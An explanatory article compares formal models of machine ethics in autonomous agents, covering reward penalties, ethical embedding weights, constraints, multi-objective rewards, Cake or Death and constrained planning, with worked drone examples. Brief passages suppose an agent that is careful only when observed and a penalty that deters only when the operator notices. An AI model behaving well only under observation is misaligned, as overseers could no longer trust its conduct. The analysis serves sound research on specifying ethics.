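# Comparing formal models of ethics in autonomous decision-making agents

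## How an ethical notion becomes part of an agent

Machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, studies how machines should behave toward people and other machines, and how to build machines that behave that way. Researchers turn a moral notion, such as harm or fairness, into a number to maximise, a condition to satisfy or a rule for changing behaviour, so that a program can compute with it. Software now takes part in driving, lending and medical decisions. Nobody can correct each step of a program that acts on its own, so any ethical limits must be in place before it acts.

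Formal models of ethics are about "explicit" ethical agents, which represent an ethical principle and compute with it. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) places these agents third on a four-level scale that the philosopher James Moor drew up in 2006. Machines at the first level only have an ethical impact, like the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved children in Qatar's camel races. A cash machine is at the second level, an "implicit" ethical agent, because its programmers made it handle money accurately but it has no representation of honesty. "Full" ethical agents, at the fourth level, can justify their judgements and have consciousness and free will. So far, only people are full ethical agents.

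### A drone with two routes

An agent is a system that observes a situation, chooses among actions and affects what happens next. For example, a delivery drone at its depot with a parcel aboard can fly straight over a crowded square, which takes four minutes, or around the square over empty ground, which takes eight. The drone's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Always fly straight" is a policy, and so is "fly straight only when the square is empty".

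The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, written as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, r, \gamma)$ in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025). $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states (where the drone is, how full the square is), $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, and $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Under this assumption, an operator's promise yesterday to keep the drone away from a resident's garden can affect the drone's choice today only if some variable in the current state records it.

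The reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers build the agent to maximise the expected long-run total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ for the second and so on, $\pi$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over everything that chance may do while the agent follows it. In reinforcement learning the agent finds a good policy by trial and error, without a programmer writing the policy down.

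Suppose the operator gives the drone 14 points for a delivery and subtracts 1 point for each minute in the air. The straight route earns 10 points and the detour 6, ignoring the discount, which hardly matters on so short a flight. Nothing in this reward function refers to the people in the square, so the drone takes the straight route over them.

Now add a risk. On one flight in a thousand, whichever the route, a propeller guard comes loose and falls. Over the square it injures someone; over empty ground it hurts nobody. The Markov decision process holds this as a transition probability, which is enough to predict how often each policy will injure people. It is not enough to answer a question about one particular accident: would this pedestrian have escaped if the drone had gone around? That takes a causal model, a set of equations that says how each variable depends on others. One equation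 will do here:

$$\text{Injury} = \text{Loose} \times \text{Over}$$

*Loose* is 1 if the guard comes loose on this flight, and *Over* is 1 if the drone crosses the square. After the accident, both are 1. If we change *Over* to 0, *Loose* stays at 1 because the guard would have come loose anyway. *Injury* then becomes 0, meaning the pedestrian would have been unhurt.

### Three ways to write "avoid harm"

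Harm is an ethical construct, a notion that nobody can observe directly, so designers have to choose something computable to stand in for it. The formula, rule or procedure they choose is called an operationalisation. The drone's engineers can choose from at least three operationalisations of "avoid harm", which give different results.

Designers can write a penalty that subtracts $h$ points for each injury. The straight route is then worth $10 - h/1000$ on average and the detour 6, so the drone switches routes at $h = 4000$. With a penalty of 1,000 it flies over the crowd, and with 10,000 it goes around. The switching point also depends on factors unrelated to injury. If the parcel is urgent, so that each minute subtracts 5 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to 20,000 and the drone with the 10,000-point penalty flies over the crowd again.

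A text-based agent from 2023 with an "artificial conscience" implements this sort of penalty, and *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses it as a baseline. A language model predicts how immoral each candidate action is, how much disutility it causes and how much it seeks power, and these scores lower the action's estimated value during training. Because the penalty depends on predicted scores, it is one step further removed from actual harm.

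The engineers can instead write a constraint, a condition that the drone's policy must satisfy however much reward breaking it would bring. For example, they could require that the chance of injuring anyone be at most 1 in 10,000 per flight. The straight route, with a chance of 1 in 1,000, is then ruled out however urgent the flight is. Someone still has to choose the limit, and the drone must stay at the depot on any day when every route exceeds it.

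They can also define harm by comparison with a default action, counting a person as harmed if she ends up worse off than she would have been under that default. If the default is the detour, the drone harmed the injured pedestrian. But if a cyclist would otherwise have knocked the pedestrian down at the same instant, with the same injury, the comparison yields no harm, while the penalty formula still subtracts $h$ points. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) lists outcomes that would have occurred whatever the machine did among the practical difficulties of judging by consequences. The choice of default also matters. If the parcel is an asthma inhaler, the detour delays it by four minutes, which leaves the patient worse off than the straight route would, but much better off than no delivery.

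Designers can also combine these forms. *Moral Reinforcement Learning Using Actual Causation* (2022) proposes a constraint that the agent should not cause harm, and uses a formal theory of causation to determine what counts as a cause. Better optimisation does not show whether any such formula measures the ethical notion it is named after, which is a question of construct validity.

### What the moral theories ask for

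Consequentialism judges an action by its results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, holds that the right action is the one that produces the greatest overall well-being. A utilitarian drone would weigh the chance of an injury against a four-minute delay, considering everyone affected, and take the route with the greater expected well-being.

Deontology judges an action by whether it follows the relevant duties and rules. A deontological drone with a duty not to endanger bystanders would not cross the square even when doing so would do more good on balance.

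Virtue ethics puts character before individual actions. A good action shows dispositions such as justice, courage or temperance. A virtuous drone, if one can exist, would go around because it is careful by disposition, regardless of who is watching or how much the delivery pays.

Ghasemi and Crowley describe the standard translation into reinforcement learning. Duties become constraints, formal specifications and monitors that check the agent as it runs, while outcomes become rewards that engineers write by hand or learn from people's preferences. They argue that virtues should become lasting dispositions of the policy, tested by changing the agent's incentives or partners and checking whether the behaviour persists. One existing method they discuss maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda D$, where $R$ is the ordinary return and $D$ measures how far the agent's action probabilities lie from those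 of a "virtue prior", a template of virtuous behaviour. A person supplies this template, which contains all of the method's moral content. In a role-playing environment modelled on the game *Papers, Please*, the agent took the virtuous action more often as $\lambda$ grew, approaching the template's frequency. A large $\lambda$ has to produce this result, so the result is weak evidence of a lasting disposition.

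Each translation of an ethical notion into a formal model loses some of its meaning. In an example from Tolmeijer and colleagues, John tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but, because he is badly informed, tells her the truth. A Kantian would call his action wrong because of the intention, but a constraint against false statements would allow it. Tolmeijer and colleagues also point out that two utilitarian measures of well-being can give different verdicts on the same case. The loss is greatest with virtue. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey for computer scientists, expects virtuous agents to have "an inner drive to be perceived favourably by others". That is closer to vanity, since a drone built to this description would need to be careful only when others could observe it.

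### Good, right and the reward signal

There is another way into the problem, which is to ask what kind of moral word can apply to which part of an agent before choosing any moral theory. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, take it. Metanormative theory studies the structure that morality shares with other domains that have standards, such as law and self-interest. It sorts the vocabulary into classes:

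- evaluative terms: good, bad, better, worse;
- deontic terms: right, wrong, required, forbidden;
- fittingness terms: appropriate, justified, warranted;
- reason terms: a reason for, a reason against.

Fittingness, the least familiar of these, concerns an agent's response, including what the agent responds to. A donation to Doctors Without Borders is fitting if the donor gives because people are dying, but not if the donor gives because most doctors have brown eyes.

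The most important contrast for reinforcement learning is between good and right. Unlike rightness, goodness comes in degrees, so one route can be better than another. An action can also be neither good nor bad, but it must be either right or wrong. Following the philosopher Selim Berker, Knoks and Slavkovik also treat good and bad, but not right and wrong, as dependent on the available alternatives. Utilitarians would dispute this last point, because they consider an action right only if no available alternative does better.

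A reward is a number and so comes in degrees. It can therefore express how good something is, or perhaps the strength of a reason, but it cannot by itself express rightness. The full scheme runs as follows, where a state-action pair is an action taken in a given situation:

| Part of the agent | Deontic | Evaluative | Fittingness | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pair, locally | yes | yes | yes | no |
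| State-action pair, globally | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Policy | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Reward signal | no | yes | no | yes |

The drone example shows the difference between "locally" and "globally". The drone loses a point for each minute in the air, so each minute of flight is locally bad. The same minutes are globally good because they belong to the best available policy. For the same reason, they are right and choosing them is fitting. Knoks and Slavkovik derive rightness and fittingness this way in their text, but the derivation supports only the global entries. They give no separate argument for the deontic and fittingness entries in the local row. The reasons column is empty for actions and policies because a reason is a fact that favours an action, such as the fact that there are people below, and not a property of the action.

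Up to this point, the reward stands for the agent's self-interest. On their account, morality is a separate domain with the same structure and needs its own reward function, like the one in the 2016 "Cake or Death" toy problem. The drone with the injury penalty has no separate moral reward function. Its single function adds the operator's delivery points to the pedestrian's safety, so the policy that maximises the sum is best for a mixture of profit and morality rather than for either one.

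Even a purely moral reward function gives only one number per step. Knoks and Slavkovik object to reading that number as a reason, because several reasons usually bear on one action and because reasons come in kinds that do not simply add up. In their example, you can keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner only by letting a child drown. You ought to save the child, but the promise remains, and it explains why you feel you should apologise to your friend afterwards.

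Suppose the drone's detour scores +3. That may be 3 points for safety with nothing subtracted, or 10 points for safety minus 7 for making a patient wait for her inhaler. The drone flies the same route in both cases. Somebody deserves an explanation only in the second case, but the total score doesn't distinguish it from the first.

Defenders of the single reward seem right that an agent which must take one route needs one ranking in the end, and that a reward function can give the patient more weight in some states than in others. One number can therefore be enough to produce the right choices, but not to justify them, because justifying a choice means citing the separate considerations, which the sum no longer contains. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps these considerations apart by giving the agent a vector of rewards, one for each value. One policy dominates another if it does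 at least as well on every component and better on at least one. Usually several undominated policies remain, and choosing among them requires something outside the vector. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether all such designs must ultimately fall back on a single number.

### From logic to learned policies

Early machine ethics mostly avoided this difficulty because most of its machines did not use rewards. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers that describe 48 machines. Of the 50 entries in their technical classification, 33 use logical reasoning (19 use nothing else) and 2 use reinforcement learning. A rule such as "do not cross an occupied square" translates almost directly into a logical formula, from which a program can derive whether a route is permissible. This probably helps explain which theories researchers chose. Of the entries, 15 are purely deontological, 9 are purely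 consequentialist, and none relies on virtue ethics alone. However, somebody has to foresee every exception to a rule, and each exception makes the rule longer. Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one.

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, continued from where that survey stopped. They found that publications rose from 2020 onward and peaked in 2023. Their search returned 605 papers, but it is unclear how many they kept, since they give 62 in their introduction and 48 in their account of the method. The reward had become the usual place to put the ethics. In their tables, where a paper can appear more than once, 22 papers change the reward function and 8 change the policy. Thirteen use multi-objective methods, 7 use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, and only 3 use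 constrained or safe reinforcement learning.

The reviewers' counts by moral theory are less reliable: 12 deontological papers, 11 consequentialist, 4 on virtue, and 13 that take their values from human experts. Most of the papers name no theory, and the reviewers classed a paper as consequentialist if it did not explicitly mention rules or norms. A paper that writes social norms into a reward and then maximises the total counts as deontological. Surveys also label the same work differently. Zhong and colleagues list seven virtue-based works where the 2020 survey listed none, but part of that increase comes from relabelling, since the 2020 survey had already included one of the seven, by Thornton and colleagues on automated cars, under "configurable ethics".

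The two surveys also don't measure the move to reinforcement learning directly, since the 2024 reviewers searched only for papers that mention it. Still, the difference between 2 entries out of 50 and several dozen papers a few years later is probably too large for search terms alone to explain. The work has since spread to agents built on language models. *MoralReason* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to their moral decisions. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) returns to the older concern with reasons and tries to build them into the learning agent.

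Researchers rarely compared rival models in the period that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed. Few teams shared a test environment, and most compared their ethical agent with a baseline that had no ethics, which any sensible penalty or constraint should beat.

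## Ethical values written into the reward

The commonest way to give a learning agent an ethical component is addition. The designer keeps the reward for the task, writes a second reward that is positive for praiseworthy steps and negative for objectionable ones, and trains the agent on the sum:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + w \times R_{\text{ethical}}$$

The drone's penalty of $h$ points per injury has this form, with $R_{\text{ethical}} = -1$ for an injury and $w = h$. Any standard learning algorithm can maximise the sum, so nothing else about the agent has to change. This probably explains much of the method's popularity. The designer still has to decide what $R_{\text{ethical}}$ should measure and how large $w$ should be.

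### Choosing the weight

Most designers set the weight by trial and error. *ME* (Rigley, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) cites papers on self-driving cars in which the penalty for a collision ranges from 10 to 1,000 points. It also cites an experiment in which experts needed four attempts on average to write a working reward function for a grid of sixteen squares. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar) stresses that the weight an agent needs depends on the scale of its task rewards, as it did when the drone's parcel was urgent.

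Their remedy, which they call ethical embedding, is to compute the weight. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, derive it from a definition of a moral value. A value such as civility consists of a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and a function that scores actions from −1 to 1 by how praiseworthy they are. The agent loses a point for each norm it violates ($R_N$) and gains the score of any praiseworthy action ($R_E$). Blameworthy actions that no norm forbids receive a reward of zero. The two parts of the reward are separate because some actions, such as charity, are good without being required.

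A policy is "ethical" if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as any policy can. It is "ethical-optimal" if it also does best at the task among the ethical policies. The embedding problem is to find the smallest $w$ for which every policy that maximises $R_{\text{task}} + w(R_N + R_E)$ is ethical-optimal.

The worked example is a "public civility game". An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another pedestrian, or carry it to a bin. It gets 20 points at its destination and −1 at every other step, −1 for hitting the pedestrian and +1 for using the bin. Only three policies are best for some positive weight:

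| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside whoever is there | 4.67 | −0.5 | $w$ below 5.2 |
| Never hits anyone, but does not always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | $w$ from 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | $w$ above 7 |

The algorithm finds the last threshold by comparing the two policies with the most ethical value. The bin policy scores higher when $0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w$, which gives $w > 7$.

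Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if the decision process is finite and an ethical policy exists, some weight $w$ is large enough that no unethical policy is optimal. Each unethical deterministic policy falls short of the ethical value by a fixed amount, and a large enough $w$ makes that shortfall outweigh whatever the policy gains on the task. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies, the largest weight needed for any one of them works for all of them.

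The guarantee applies to the best policy, which the agent still has to learn. At $w = 7.1$, the weight chosen for the game, the bin policy is worth 2.294 and the next-best policy 2.282, so a learner that came within one per cent of the optimum could settle on the wrong policy. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error, did find the bin policy in this small game. (The report of that run gives the weight as 0.71 and the ethical value as 2.4. Either these are misprints or the ethical rewards were ten times as large, in which case the smaller weight has exactly the same effect.) A larger weight would widen the gap, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the minimum weight to keep the agent's environment close to the original.

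The condition that an ethical policy exists is also demanding, because a single policy must keep every norm and still earn as much praise as any policy that breaks them. Suppose the drone has a norm against crossing an occupied square and earns praise for getting an inhaler to a patient within five minutes. If the straight route across the square takes four minutes and the only detour takes eight, the drone cannot both keep the norm and earn the praise, so no ethical policy exists and the theorem does not apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately exclude moral dilemmas, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that where good arguments support every option, a machine cannot do more harm than a person would. Even if he is right, designers most need to know what the agent will do in the excluded cases.

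The weight also depends on which situations the designer considers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* applies the same algorithm to a simulation with a penalty for pushing people and a reward for rescuing them. A weight of 0.53 is enough to make the agent behave ethically if every episode begins in the same state, but covering every possible starting state requires 3.56. The agent then trained for 30,000 episodes at a weight of 3.45, slightly below what the guarantee for every state requires. It learned that it need not rush to a person whom it can still reach in time later, which a rule of "rescue first" would miss.

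### Compromises that no weight selects

Ethical embedding is always designed to produce the policy with the most ethical value available. People often want a compromise instead, and a weighted sum can fail to produce one whatever the weight.

Give the drone a third route, along the edge of the square, which takes six and a half minutes. Score each route for the task as before, and for safety on a scale from 0 to 10:

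| Route | Task | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 0 | $10$ |
| Edge | 7.5 | 4 | $7.5 + 4w$ |
| Detour | 6 | 10 | $6 + 10w$ |

No route dominates another. The edge route beats the straight one only if $w$ exceeds 0.625 and beats the detour only if $w$ is below 0.25, and no weight satisfies both conditions. As the designer raises the weight, the drone therefore switches from the straight route to the detour at $w = 0.4$ and never takes the edge route. On a plot of each policy's task value against its ethical value, a linear weighting can only select points on the boundary of the convex hull, and the edge route lies inside it.

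The edge route can be preferable even though tossing a coin between the other two gives better averages on both counts, 8 for the task and 5 for safety. Suppose the patient needs a delivery worth at least 7 task points and the people below are owed at least 3 safety points on every flight. Only the edge route meets both requirements, since one of the other routes falls short on safety and the other on the task. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest this kind of selection, with a minimum threshold for each value, as one use of a vector of rewards.

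When there are several moral values, the designer needs several weights or an order of priority. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the embedding to ordered values. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has to respect safety, comfort and "achievement", which is its own goal of reaching its destination. The vehicle's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

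Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this design to a single reward because it keeps moral considerations separate, but they raise two objections. First, a fixed order ranks one consideration above another in every situation, whereas most philosophers think that a promise can give way to a child's welfare in one case and outweigh it in another. Second, achievement looks like self-interest, so a designer who ranks it above a moral value has trained the agent to put its own goal before that value. Always ranking achievement last easily answers the second objection, but the first is harder to answer because someone would have to specify how the order changes with the situation.

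### Cake or Death

The approaches so far assume that the designer knows the ethical reward. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) drops that assumption. Its agent has to maximise one "true" ethical utility function but cannot observe which function it is. The paper treats the function's identity as a hidden fact about the environment in a partially observable Markov decision process, where the agent acts on its beliefs about the state and revises them as it makes observations.

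Their first example is Cake or Death, an absurd problem that Stuart Armstrong devised. The agent does not know whether baking cakes for people or killing them is ethical, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one person a cake, kill three people, or ask a companion which is ethical and then act. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. Everything else, including asking, earns 0.

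| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent does best by asking, which Abel and colleagues call sensible. Their formulation fixes a fault Armstrong found in an earlier one, where the agent maximised an average of the candidate utilities. That average changed as the agent learned, so the agent could have an incentive to avoid the answer. In Abel and colleagues' formulation, the objective stays the same and only the agent's estimate of it changes.

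Knoks and Slavkovik object to the word "sensible". Under the agent's true ethical utility function, killing three people is morally right in one of the two states, and any morally best policy includes it. They compare this to an agent that is unsure whether reason requires it to eat nutritious food or to kill itself, and that sensibly inquires before doing either. They also argue that the policy counts as sensible because it maximises expected reward, which is different from being morally good or right, and that if it is also moral, this is incidental.

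Abel and colleagues have a partial defence, since an agent that doesn't know which state it is in cannot simply do what is right in that state, and we would ask a person to find out first. But the calculation supports the objection. The agent's good behaviour in the example comes from being able to ask a free question and has little to do with the ethics in the reward. If it cannot ask, the agent kills, because at even odds the expected reward is 1.5 for killing and 0.5 for baking. It also kills if asking reduces the reward by more than half a point. Without the question, it kills whenever it thinks the probability that killing is right is above one quarter, so it can be 70 per cent confident that killing is wrong and still do it. This happens because the model has no penalty for a wrong choice. Wrongly killing three people scores 0, the same as wrongly baking a cake. A penalty of a little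 over 2 points for a wrongful killing would make baking the better guess at even odds.

Their second example, Burning Room, is just as sensitive to hand-set numbers. A robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire and doesn't know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the long way round is worth 5.7 whichever the owner prefers. The short way through the fire is worth 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and −11 if the owner prefers the robot. Asking reduces the reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask when there is a fire. If the two preferences are equally likely, however, asking yields the average of 5.7 and 6.5, less 0.5, which is 5.6. This is worse than the 5.7 for taking the long way without asking. Asking is better only if the robot is more than 62.5 per cent sure that the owner prefers the object.

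### Rewards taken from a domain model

Rigley and colleagues propose taking the numbers in the reward from a mathematical model instead of having the programmer choose them. Ecologists and emergency planners already use such models to make morally serious decisions, so they argue that an agent in the same field should learn from the same models. They describe this as cutting out "the error-prone middle human", though the principles still come from people.

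The experiments tested the idea on three drone tasks, each on a 20 by 20 grid. One drone drops aid in a disaster area, one crosses a game reserve without scaring the animals, and one carries a defibrillator to a person in cardiac arrest. Each task had five gridworlds. In each gridworld, one agent trained on a modelled reward and five trained on successive hand-set rewards, for a total of 90 experiments.

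The hand-set rewards are lists of constants. The disaster drone gets $c_1$ for entering a "hotspot" with high population and GDP, $c_2$ for reaching its destination, and −1 for entering any other square. The best of five attempts used $c_1 = 10$ and $c_2 = 100$. In the reserve, the best attempt subtracted 50 for entering a square where wildlife would flee and gave 10 for reaching the destination. For the defibrillator, subtracting 1 for every square worked best.

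The modelled reward gives 50 points for the destination and $\mu(s')$ for entering any other square $s'$. In the disaster task, $\mu$ comes from three regression formulas for predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, where $G$ is the square's GDP, $A$ its area and $P$ its population (coefficients rounded):

$$\text{Deaths} = 975.8 - 0.439G + 0.0004A + 0.070P$$
$$\text{Affected} = 205{,}645 - 96.7G + 0.095A + 18.0P$$
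$$\text{Cost} = 17{,}968 + 476.6G + 0.043A + 0.244P$$

The agent's reward is the product of the three, minus the largest such product on the grid:

$$\mu = \text{Deaths} \times \text{Affected} \times \text{Cost} - \max(\text{Deaths} \times \text{Affected} \times \text{Cost})$$

The subtraction keeps the reward at or below zero, so that the drone does not circle for ever over a needy square.

In the reserve, $\mu$ is the negative of the difference between two runs of the Lotka–Volterra model, one for the undisturbed ecosystem and one for the ecosystem after the drone's visit. The model is a standard pair of equations for how predator and prey numbers affect each other. For the defibrillator, $\mu$ is the expected survival rate, $0.549\,t^{-0.584}$, again minus its maximum, where $t$ is the time to the patient in minutes. Expected survival is about 55 per cent at one minute and 21 per cent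 at five.

| Task | Measure | Modelled reward against the five hand-set ones |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | Predicted damage along the route, in total and per square | Above the hand-set average in 4 of 5 gridworlds (total) and 3 of 5 (per square); the best hand-set agent sometimes won |
| Game reserve | Change in animal numbers and in predator–prey dynamics | No change of either kind in any gridworld; hand-set agents caused significantly more |
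| Defibrillator | Expected survival | Above the hand-set average; level with the best hand-set agent |

Rigley and colleagues conclude that modelled rewards are more consistent and better on average. In two tasks, however, the scores come from the same formulas that trained the modelled agent. "Damage relieved" is the damage that the three regressions predict, and expected survival is calculated with the survival formula. A good score in these tasks shows that the agent learned what its designers trained it on, but it is not independent evidence that the drone's route was ethical. In the reserve, the measure of predator–prey dynamics also appears to come from the training model, but both kinds of reward used the count of animals scared away, so the comparison is fairer.

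That makes the reserve the best result for the method, though some of the gap there may reflect how easy each reward is to learn from. The modelled agent found a route that disturbed nothing in all five gridworlds, so such a route existed. The hand-set reward deducted 50 points for each disturbance and at most 1 for an ordinary step, so that route should usually have been the best under it too. The hand-set agents probably failed to find it in training.

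It is odder that the modelled agent could lose in the disaster task when scored by its own formula. The subtraction is a likely explanation. Every extra square adds its predicted damage to the drone's score but lowers the drone's reward or, at best, leaves it unchanged, so training favours short routes even though the scoring favours long ones. Comparing the model with an average also makes it look better, because the five hand-set rewards were successive drafts by one programmer, who would deploy the best one. Against the best drafts, the modelled reward ties in one task and sometimes loses in another. The two kinds of defibrillator agent also trained with different learning rates and discount factors, so the reward was not the only difference between them.

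The multiplication has no real ethical justification. Rigley and colleagues assume that deaths, people affected and damage costs are equally important, because disasters also harm growth and growth affects death rates, but equal importance is not a reason to multiply them. In a product, equal percentage changes have equal effects, so doubling the repair bill counts as much as doubling the deaths. For example, a district with 10 predicted deaths, 1,000 people affected and costs of 100 scores 1,000,000, while one with 20 deaths, 1,000 affected and costs of 40 scores 800,000. The aid goes to the first district, although half as many people are predicted to die there. The task is supposed to represent utilitarianism, but a utilitarian would convert all three quantities into well-being and add them.

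The regressions make this worse because higher GDP lowers predicted deaths and people affected but raises predicted costs. With the other inputs at zero and GDP low, one more unit of GDP cuts predicted deaths and people affected by about 0.05 per cent each and raises predicted costs by 2.7 per cent, so the product of the three rises. Other things equal, the drone then prefers the richer square, even though the formulas predict fewer deaths there. With the regressions, the programmer did not have to invent coefficients, but somebody still had to make the moral decision, which was how to combine the predictions.

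### What a reward on single steps cannot express

Even a designer with perfect numbers can run into a limit, because a Markov reward looks at one step at a time. Suppose the drone's route passes two neighbours with identical gardens. It may fly across both or around both, but crossing one neighbour's garden and sparing the other's would be unfair. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the rewards for crossing the first and second garden, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the rewards for going around. Then

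$$(c_1 + c_2) + (g_1 + g_2) = (c_1 + g_2) + (g_1 + c_2).$$

The left side adds up the two even-handed policies and the right side the two unfair ones. Since the sums are equal, the even-handed policies cannot both score higher than both unfair ones, whatever the four numbers are. Discounting shrinks the second garden's rewards by the same factor in every policy, so the sums stay equal. The designer can make the drone cross both gardens or make it cross neither, but cannot let it choose between those two options while ruling out favouritism.

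In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and other colleagues proved the general result for three ways to specify what an agent should do: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of whole histories. Each way allows some specifications that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or show that none exists.

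The garden case can be solved if the state records what the drone did at the first garden. A penalty for doing something different at the second is then an ordinary reward on a single step. A "reward machine" does this systematically, using a small automaton that tracks relevant events and changes the reward accordingly. It can also handle promises, debts and turn-taking, as long as the designer knows in advance which parts of the past matter.

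Other limits remain however much memory is added. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023), showed that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several objectives only if that ranking amounts to a weighted sum of the objectives. Neither maximizing the worst-off value nor giving ethics strict priority amounts to a weighted sum. This is compatible with the embedding theorem, which guarantees only that the top-ranked policy is the right one, so the order of the others can be wrong. For example, strict priority ranks a slow policy that never hits anyone above a fast one that hits a pedestrian once in a million trips, but under any fixed weight a large enough gain in speed reverses that order. Such errors matter because training often stops short of the best policy.

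A reward cannot express most forms of caution about risk either, because these depend on the spread of possible totals and only the average total counts. It also cannot express "modal" requirements, which concern what the agent could do, such as "always be able to land without hitting anyone." Whether a safe landing is possible depends on how the surroundings work, so a reward written before anyone knows this cannot mark the positions to avoid. Designers can state such goals directly, as a function of several expected totals or as a condition on which states remain reachable, but they then need specialized learning algorithms and lose the convenience of the weighted sum.

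## Duties and prohibitions as constraints

To keep a safety rule from being weighed against profit, a designer can leave the reward unchanged and restrict the policies the agent may choose from. The agent then maximises its task reward only over policies that satisfy a moral principle.

Suppose that breaking a rule gains the drone 10 points and brings a penalty of $w$ points with probability $q$, which may be the chance that someone gets hurt or the chance that the operator notices. The penalty deters the drone only if $w \times q$ exceeds 10, so $w$ has to exceed 100 when $q$ is 1 in 10, and 10,000 when $q$ is 1 in 1,000. A prohibition on the act itself has no such threshold, but it still depends on detection. If a camera misses nine people out of ten, violations will go undetected under a prohibition as well as under a penalty.

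Some constraints act much like penalties. The engineers' limit is 1 injury in 10,000 flights, and the straight route injures someone on 1 flight in 1,000. If the limit applies to the average and the drone may choose its route at random, it can fly straight over the crowd on one flight in ten and take the detour on the others. Its average risk is then 1 in 10,000, and it earns 6.4 points per flight instead of the 6 it would earn by always taking the detour. The drone behaves as if each injury carried a penalty of 4,000 points, which would make the two routes equally good. The designer sets only the limit, and the penalty follows from the optimisation and changes with the task rewards. But the people in the square during a straight flight still face a risk of 1 in 1,000. To protect them, the designer has to apply the limit to each flight after the random choice, not to the average.

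### Ethically compliant planning

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give the general form of the problem:

$$\text{maximise } V^\pi \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi)$$

$V^\pi$ is the expected discounted task reward of policy $\pi$, and $\rho$ is a moral principle that classifies a whole policy as moral or immoral. The agent needs the policy with the highest $V^\pi$ among those that $\rho$ permits. A policy can be described by how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions given less weight. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so if the moral principle is also linear in them, linear programming can find the best permitted policy. Three moral theories have been encoded this way.

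Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong because a deity commands or forbids it. The encoding is a set $F$ of forbidden states, and the agent may take no action that has any chance of leading to one:

$$T(s, \pi(s), f) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } f \text{ in } F,$$

where $T$ is the transition probability.

The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several "prima facie" duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, each of which can give way to a weightier one. A formal model can encode this view as a constraint by assigning a penalty to each neglected duty and requiring that the expected total penalty not exceed a tolerance.

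For virtue ethics, the designer supplies "moral trajectories", which are sequences of states and actions from a moral exemplar. The agent may take an action in a state only if an exemplar took that action in that state.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the encodings on a simulated self-driving car making three trips across a city. On each road the car meets light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2, and then drives 10 mph below the speed limit, at the limit or 10 mph above it. The "price of morality" is the largest loss of task value in any state compared with a car that has no ethics, here as a percentage:

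| Encoding | Requirement | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divine command | Never speed | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command | Never speed, and slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
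| Virtue | Cautious exemplars | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue | Cautious exemplars who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

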